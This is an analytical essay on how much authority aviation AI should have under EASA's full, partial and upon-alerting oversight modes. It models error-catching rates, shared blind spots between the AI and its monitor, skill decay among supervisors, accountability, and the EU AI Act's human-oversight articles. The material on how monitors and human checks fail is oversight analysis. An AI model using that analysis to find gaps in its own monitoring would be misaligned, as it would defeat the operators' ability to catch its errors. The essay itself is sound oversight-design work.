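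Aircraft makers have taken a more modest approach. Many modern aircraft suppress non-critical alerts during the fast part of the take-off roll, according to *Rejected Takeoff*, a page on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. The pilot still decides, but with fewer distractions. Leaving the decision to the pilot may be wise, because Inagaki's analysis covers only engine-failure alerts, and by one count 82% of high-speed rejections had nothing to do with the engines. A computer with authority over the decision would need to recognise those other problems too.

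Time matters in a similar way when a car could either warn its driver or brake by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who hasn't reacted to a car braking hard ahead. A warning prevents the crash with probability:

*chance of detecting the danger × chance of detecting that the driver isn't braking × chance that the driver responds properly*

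Automatic braking removes the last term. If the three chances are 95%, 98% and 70%, a warning prevents 65% of these crashes and automatic braking prevents 93%. (Multiplying the first two terms assumes that the car's two judgements fail independently.)

When the car wrongly detects a danger, automatic braking is worse than a warning, because needless braking could cause a collision from behind, while a needless warning is only annoying. The car can reduce such mistakes by waiting for more evidence, but this improves automatic braking more than warnings, because a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond.

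### A thousand aircraft conflicts

To compare EASA's three modes, suppose an AI system handles 1,000 conflicts between aircraft, each time by telling one aircraft to turn, climb or descend, and that 10 of these instructions are wrong.

Under full authority, a controller spends 20 seconds checking each decision and catches 80% of the errors. Under partial authority, the controller checks half of the decisions the same way and watches the other half for 5 seconds each, catching 50% of the errors in the watched half. Errors are equally common in both halves. Under upon-alerting authority, a monitor flags 9 of the 10 errors and about 50 of the 990 correct decisions. The controller spends 40 seconds on each alert, because the situation is unfamiliar, and catches 80% of the flagged errors.

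| Mode | Errors caught | Errors left | Controller's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 2 | 5.6 hours |
| Partial | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 hours |
| Upon-alerting | 7.2 | 2.8 | 39 minutes |

Full authority leaves the fewest errors but takes more than eight times as long as upon-alerting authority. It takes 4.9 more hours and catches 0.8 more errors, or about one for every six extra hours. That seems a good use of time if an error could lead to a midair collision. If the AI made only one error in 1,000, though, catching each extra error would take about 60 hours. As the AI improves, full authority becomes harder to justify, even if people check as well as before.

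Partial authority does worse than upon-alerting authority here on both errors and time, partly because the controller divides the decisions without regard to risk. If the half that gets a full check contains 8 of the 10 errors, only 2.6 errors remain, slightly fewer than under upon-alerting authority. Designers who choose partial authority should therefore know which decisions are risky and give the system the rest.

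### What decides the ranking

Changing a single assumption can change the ranking. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest. The last two rows cover harmful outcomes of any kind, including those the controller causes.

| Change | Full | Partial | Upon-alerting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Tired controllers catch 50% in routine checks | 5 | 5 | 2.8 |
| The monitor flags only 4 of the 10 errors | 2 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
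| A quarter of overrides come too late, unless the action waits for a check | 2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Controllers wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions they look at | 11.9 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

Under upon-alerting authority, the monitor flags 90% of errors and controllers catch 80% of those, or 72% of all errors. Full authority leaves fewer errors only if controllers, who may tire, catch more than 72% in routine checks. If people were equally good at checking in both modes, full authority would always catch at least as many errors, because upon-alerting controllers check only the errors the monitor flags. The safety case for upon-alerting authority therefore depends on people checking 59 alerts better than they check 1,000 decisions, which is plausible given the evidence on missed checks. If controllers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, full authority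 would leave 8.6 errors.

A monitor that relies on the same data as the AI may miss the same errors. If it flags only 4 of 10 errors, a controller who corrects every flagged error still leaves 6. Shared blind spots can also cause harm in modes where the person is supposed to be watching. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes a 2001 study by Metzger and Parasuraman in which air traffic controllers monitored a radar display with an aid that predicted conflicts. In one scenario, the aid missed a conflict because it had no information about a pilot's plan to change course. Controllers noticed the conflict late or not at all. Those who missed it had looked at the radar less often than when they faced the same conflict without the aid.

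Under full authority, no override comes too late if the system waits for the controller's check, but the wait also delays correct decisions by 20 seconds. If that delay made 3 of the 990 correct resolutions come too late, full authority would leave 5 unresolved conflicts instead of 2.

Controllers who review every decision have 990 chances to reverse a correct one. If they do so 1% of the time and each reversal is harmful, full authority produces 11.9 harmful outcomes, more than the 10 errors the AI would have made with nobody checking. The break-even rate is about 0.8% under full authority and about 14.5% under upon-alerting authority, where only 50 or so correct decisions reach the controller. Controllers may well reverse correct decisions more often under upon-alerting authority, because an alert suggests that something is wrong. If they reversed 10% of the correct decisions that the monitor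 flagged, the total would rise to 7.8 harmful outcomes. But many wrong overrides would be harmless, because there is often more than one safe way to separate two aircraft.

One formula covers all these changes:

*harmful outcomes = AI errors × (1 − share reviewed × share caught × share caught in time) + correct decisions reviewed × share harmfully reversed*

For partial authority, the formula applies separately to the checked and the watched decisions. It would need another term to account for the delay to correct decisions. If operators never override correct decisions, the AI's error rate doesn't affect the ranking, because it changes the number of errors in every mode by the same proportion. If they sometimes do, a more accurate AI makes broad review less attractive, because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct decisions that operators could override.

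The three shares in the brackets also affect each other, so Sorkin and Woods' point about thresholds matters. Suppose the designers make the monitor so sensitive that it flags 99% of errors but also 300 correct decisions. The controller then has about 3.4 hours of alerts. If the extra load lowers the catch rate from 80% to 60%, 4.1 errors remain instead of 2.8.

The best mode can also depend on what the designers measure. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant. It compared automation that needs the operator's consent, automation that the operator can veto, and automation that acts and then informs the operator. The veto design finished the procedure fastest on average, but the operator's workload was lowest with the design that acted before informing the operator.

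### Moving between modes

If the ranking changes with the circumstances, it may be best to switch modes. EASA lets an end user with upon-alerting authority return to partial or full authority after an alert. After reviewing 37 accidents, Sheridan and Nadler similarly recommend moving towards manual control in abnormal situations that the automation can't handle. In the example, a controller who learns that the monitor has failed should start checking every decision. Staying with upon-alerting authority would leave all 10 errors, while full authority would leave 2 if the controller checked as well as before.

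That controller first needs enough time. If the 1,000 conflicts arise over an eight-hour shift, upon-alerting authority takes about 5 minutes of work an hour and full authority about 42. Overseeing eight such areas under upon-alerting authority would take a controller about 39 minutes an hour, but taking full authority over just one of them would raise the total to 76. An organization that plans to let controllers return to full authority therefore has to staff for that workload or have someone else ready to take over the other areas, which removes some of the savings that make upon-alerting authority attractive.

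The switch also has to come early and be obvious. In 1994 an ATR 72 airliner near Chicago was collecting ice, and the crew did not know that the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged as designed, giving the crew full control just as the aircraft rolled sharply to the right. They were surprised and could not recover. In another case that Sheridan and Nadler describe, the pilots of an Airbus A300 did not notice that the automatic throttle had disengaged, although a green indication had turned amber and a button light had gone out. The aircraft slowed to almost 40 knots below the selected speed and stalled. Some other aircraft have a disconnect warning that continues until the crew responds, which is a better model for a change of authority.

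Designers also have to decide what triggers a switch. A defined event, such as the failure of the monitor, is the easiest trigger to implement, according to Inagaki, but it may not reflect how busy a particular person is. A system could instead measure the person's workload, but the person may already have needed help by the time the measurement shows a problem. Predicting workload avoids that delay but requires a good model of how the person performs.

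Whatever the trigger, the mode shouldn't change too often. Inagaki describes an experiment in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Very short cycles disrupted performance. A sensible precaution would be to make switching back harder than the initial switch. For example, the controller could take full authority as soon as the monitor fails, but return to upon-alerting authority only after the monitor has worked properly for ten minutes.

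Letting people choose the mode can also be a problem when they are tired. In another experiment that Inagaki describes, tired participants were less likely to turn on automation when they were supposed to. Fatigue could therefore make controllers both worse at checking and less likely to leave the mode that requires the most checking.

Finally, people need to have kept the skills that the heavier mode demands. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays for staff to practise checking work that an automated checker also reviews. With the least informative checker in their illustration, the organisation detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works, and its staff detect 75.0% when it first fails. With the most informative one, the organisation detects 99.3% while the checker works, but practice no longer seems worth paying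 for, so its staff detect only 21.5% when the checker fails. At that rate, a controller who took back full authority in the example would miss almost 8 of the 10 errors.

These percentages come from a model, not from observed workers, but there is some evidence of the same pattern in medicine. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI-assisted detection was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

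Retraining people after the checker fails is too slow to protect the decisions they make in the meantime. If training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each period, Gan and Gan calculate that an organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs. A faster but cruder remedy is to let people raise more false alarms. In the model, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%. For the 1,000 conflicts, people would question 198 correct decisions instead of about 50, which takes time and creates more opportunities for wrong overrides.

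Some regulators already require recent practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. An equivalent rule for supervisors with upon-alerting authority could require regular sessions of full checking, with planted errors to measure what share they still catch.

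## Who is responsible under each mode?

Every mode leaves some errors uncaught, and someone has to answer for them. In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA says that at Levels 1 and 2 the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations", so a pilot with full or partial authority is accountable for the flight, as pilots are today. For Level 3, which includes upon-alerting authority, EASA says only that transferring authority to the system will require specific thought about accountability.

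Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for an outcome, while liability is the legal duty to compensate victims or face a penalty. EASA considers parts of accountability outside its remit. Its version of the Commission's assessment list includes a question about redress for people harmed by a system. EASA's answer refers to continuous safety assessment and safety nets in the design, which may prevent harm but don't determine who must compensate the victims if it occurs.

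Responsibility at Level 3 was still an open question in September 2026, when EASA suggested that aviation authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

### Responsibility, authority and ability

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Dynamic Balance between Humans and Automation*, offer a useful test. They argue that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

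*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

Ability means having the skill and the means to act, including information and time. A supervisor who has to answer for a crash that the rules didn't allow them to prevent has more responsibility than authority. A pilot may also have the authority to veto a landing but lack the ability, because they have only half a second to do it.

*Meaningful Human Control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) adopted the principle. Its title comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it refers to the idea that people should keep enough control over a system to be morally responsible for what it does.

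The principle doesn't excuse people who make themselves unable to respond. A pilot who falls asleep can't respond to an alert, but may be responsible for coming to work exhausted. If the airline's roster caused the exhaustion, the airline may be responsible instead.

The example of 1,000 aircraft conflicts shows how the modes differ. The AI makes 10 errors, and some remain in each mode.

| Mode | Errors left | What the controller did about them |
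|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | Checked both and missed them |
| Partial | 3.5 | Checked 1 and missed it; only watched the other 2.5 |
| Upon-alerting | 2.8 | Got an alert about 1.8 and missed them; got no alert about the other 1 |

Responsibility looks clearest under full authority because the controller has a chance to check every decision, but this mode can make someone formally responsible for a task they can only partly do. The controller here caught 80% of the errors, exactly as the designers assumed, and missed two. Blaming the controller for those two would treat an expected failure rate as a personal fault. Real people may do much worse, as Anthropic's testers did.

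A controller who approved instructions without reading them would deserve more blame. To tell the two cases apart, investigators need to know what the controller saw and for how long. EASA wants AI systems to record data for accident investigations, but recording only their outputs would not be enough.

Partial authority is more awkward because the system makes some decisions without approval, yet EASA still holds the end user accountable for the whole operation. The best argument for this is that the end user can intervene in every action. There is also a precedent, since a captain answers for the flight even when the first officer makes some of the decisions. But unlike a first officer, a virtual co-pilot has no licence to lose and can't share the blame, so the first officer's share has to go to the captain, the airline or the developer. EASA expects applicants to list each end user's responsibilities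 in advance, but at Level 2B tasks can pass between the end user and the system during the flight. Unless the system records each transfer, it may be impossible to establish afterwards which of them was meant to be doing each task.

Under upon-alerting authority, the human supervisor's responsibility should begin with the alert, and only if the alert leaves enough time to act. In the earlier example of a van on a landing pad, the supervisor had the authority to save the drone but was busy with another one, and ten seconds was too short to respond. The company that decided how many drones one person should supervise had more control over the outcome.

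### The supervisor who never gets an alert

Suppose a drone confidently mistakes a lorry's roof for a landing pad, and no alert sounds. On a literal reading of EASA's 2024 definition, the supervisor had no authority to intervene and so, by Flemisch and colleagues' principle, has no responsibility for the crash. But EASA also says that the end user oversees the operation, so a lawyer could argue that the supervisor should have noticed. The argument would be stronger under the 2021 wording, which gave an alert as only one example of a reason to override. Companies should therefore state whether their supervisors have to watch between alerts. If they do, they need few enough aircraft to watch properly.

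If the supervisor isn't responsible, the developer who set the alert threshold might be, or the company that relied on the monitor, or the authority that approved it. But each may be able to show that it did everything required. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the related problem that nobody may be fairly responsible for a machine that learns to behave in ways its maker couldn't predict. EASA's guidance narrows this gap by covering only systems that have stopped learning before approval, so the system that fails is at least the one the developer tested.

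The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Britain is bringing into force in stages, divides responsibility in roughly this way. The person in the driving seat generally commits no offence through the way an authorised car drives itself, but they lose this protection if the car signals that they must take over and they don't do so in the time allowed. An authorised company must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally. A similar rule for drones would protect a supervisor who never got an alert and give the company a strong reason to make its alerts work.

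Compensation need not depend on anyone being at fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent. But a victim still has to show that the product was defective, which could be difficult if the monitor missed no more errors than its specification allowed.

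### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) is more specific about what human oversight has to make possible. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for signs of malfunction
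- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU, a website about AI law, describes this as turning a design requirement into a staffing obligation.

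Full and partial authority fit Article 14 fairly easily in theory, because the end user can intervene in every action. Upon-alerting authority fits only if "proportionate" oversight can mean that a monitor does most of the watching. Making people aware of automation bias may not help much in either case, since it reduced only one of the two kinds of error in Skitka's experiment.

### How Article 108 brings it into aviation

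Article 14 affects aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. When the EU writes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. The staffing obligation in Article 26 is in Section 3, so Article 108 doesn't extend it to aviation, although aviation has its own rules about the competence of crews and controllers.

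Article 108 covers airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. EASA's rulemaking project also aims to enable AI in other areas, such as aerodromes, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so they may no longer hold. The dates matter less for aviation than for most industries, because Article 14 affects a drone maker or an airline only once the EU adopts aviation rules that reflect it.

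### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first draft of such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the draft addresses Levels 1 and 2, so it is relevant to full and partial authority but not to upon-alerting authority.

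These specifications are general, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the rules for each area of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal. Meanwhile, EASA already applies the guidance in its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

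Upon-alerting authority is furthest from having binding rules. Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper covers Level 3, and the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that it introduces two kinds of oversight and that EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them, which is essentially upon-alerting authority. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors in place of a human. EASA's announcement of the draft uses neither term, so the names and details are less certain than the general direction.

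If the description is accurate, delegated oversight is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which calls for oversight by "natural persons". EASA could reply that Article 108 requires aviation rules only to take Article 14 into account. It could also argue that people oversee the system indirectly, by designing the second system that monitors it. This second argument seems weaker, because Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use.

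Delegating oversight to an independent system might still be safe, because the system doesn't get bored and could respond faster than a remote supervisor. But it could share blind spots with the system it watches, and it can't be held responsible for a mistake. If both systems miss a danger, responsibility has to go to the people who built them, approved them or chose to rely on them.

### Why pilots object to giving AI authority

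The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants to avoid this problem by keeping humans as the "sole decision-making authority", as it says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical contexts, at least at the technology's current level of maturity.

The association set out its reasons in a joint paper with the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. As de Vos (2026) explains in *AI Must Support, Not Replace*, the two organisations argue that accountability and authority must align, so pilots who have to answer for the outcome need to control and understand the systems they use. In their view, AI should offer pilots options rather than directives, and pilots should always be able to override it.

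This position would permit Level 1, and probably the Level 2A systems that only carry out a pilot's decision. It would rule out partial and upon-alerting authority. A Level 2A system that decides to land unless the pilot objects would be a borderline case.

The pilots begin from much the same principle as Flemisch and colleagues, but that principle alone doesn't lead to the pilots' conclusion. Moving some responsibility to developers and operators, as British law does for self-driving cars, could also align responsibility with authority, so the pilots also need to show that people make safer decisions. They argue that AI may fail silently or give plausible but wrong answers in conditions it wasn't designed for, while an experienced pilot can tell that something doesn't look right. This is a good reason to keep a pilot involved in unfamiliar situations, but a weaker one for leaving every decision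 to the pilot, since pilots also miss errors and sometimes lose consciousness.

Pilots benefit from rules that protect their jobs, but they also have a legitimate interest in not taking the blame for decisions they didn't make. The rules EASA has published so far don't fully protect them from such blame.

### The case for allowing it

EASA's main argument is that some AI applications improve safety, either by reducing existing risks or by allowing improvements that conventional methods can't achieve. If that is true of a particular system, withholding authority from it also harms the people it would have saved. EASA also expects its proposed rules to increase innovation and efficiency.

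EASA proposes to grant this authority gradually. It told Halldale that its framework would let low-risk applications advance more quickly, limit how critical AI systems can be at first, and prohibit safety-related systems from learning while in operation. The training company CAE, speaking for industry in the same article, says the aim is to ensure that any AI system entering aviation is safe by design, whatever technology it uses.

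Proposed Issue 3 may go further by giving developers credit for safety benefits. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails. Under the draft, the required assurance level could be one step lower for a system that demonstrably made operations safer overall, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This seems reasonable in principle, but the evidence of benefit would have to be strong. Otherwise, a developer could use an optimistic estimate of the accidents a system prevents to justify less scrutiny of those it might cause.

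The two sides are closer on what to build now. In September 2026, EASA chose ten finalists from 50 entries in an AI competition, and one was a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. Its maker, Kairós, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. Approval could come sooner given how quickly AI is improving, although certification usually lags behind technology.

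Aviation professionals in general seem cautious about AI rather than opposed to it. Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation* reports an average acceptance score of 4.4 out of 7 across eight hypothetical uses of AI. Respondents' concerns included accountability.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Even if the rules match responsibility to authority, people may blame whoever was closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France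 Flight 447.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits the argument. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little to counter complacency. Uber had given one person a monitoring task that people are known to do badly.

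Full authority may create this problem more easily than upon-alerting authority. If someone approved the decision that caused an accident, the organisation can point to the approval, even if it was the 300th that day. A supervisor who never got an alert has a much better defence.

But the person closest to the accident doesn't always take all the blame. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of it eventually fell on Boeing. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four people, including managers, who worked for the air traffic control company involved in the Überlingen collision. The Überlingen case is an imperfect counterexample, because the controller on duty could not stand trial. A man who had lost his family in the collision had killed him in 2004.

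Another reply to Elish is that some responsibility makes people more careful. Skitka's students who felt less responsible for the monitoring made more errors. This doesn't prove that the feeling caused the errors, but it is a reason not to remove responsibility from end users altogether. They should answer for what they could reasonably have noticed and changed.

### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

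Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can create a false sense of security and legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

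Much of the evidence on checking supports Green's doubts about oversight, but aviation has safeguards that many government offices lack. Its end users are trained and licensed, and EASA expects developers to provide evidence that the AI itself is safe. EASA also accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA's guidance asks for a version of the evidence that Green wants. Under objective ET-02, EASA expects developers to test whether end users can oversee the system. It distinguishes acceptable reliance from overreliance by whether the end user can still do so. The objective also asks developers to ensure that the system bears "no risk" of creating overreliance, a standard that few of the aids in the experiments on checking could have met.

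A standard based on measured performance would be more realistic. If trials with planted errors showed that trained controllers catch 80% of them, the authority would have to decide whether the system is safe enough with the other 20% getting through. If it approves the system on that basis, it can't reasonably treat every later miss as the controller's failure.
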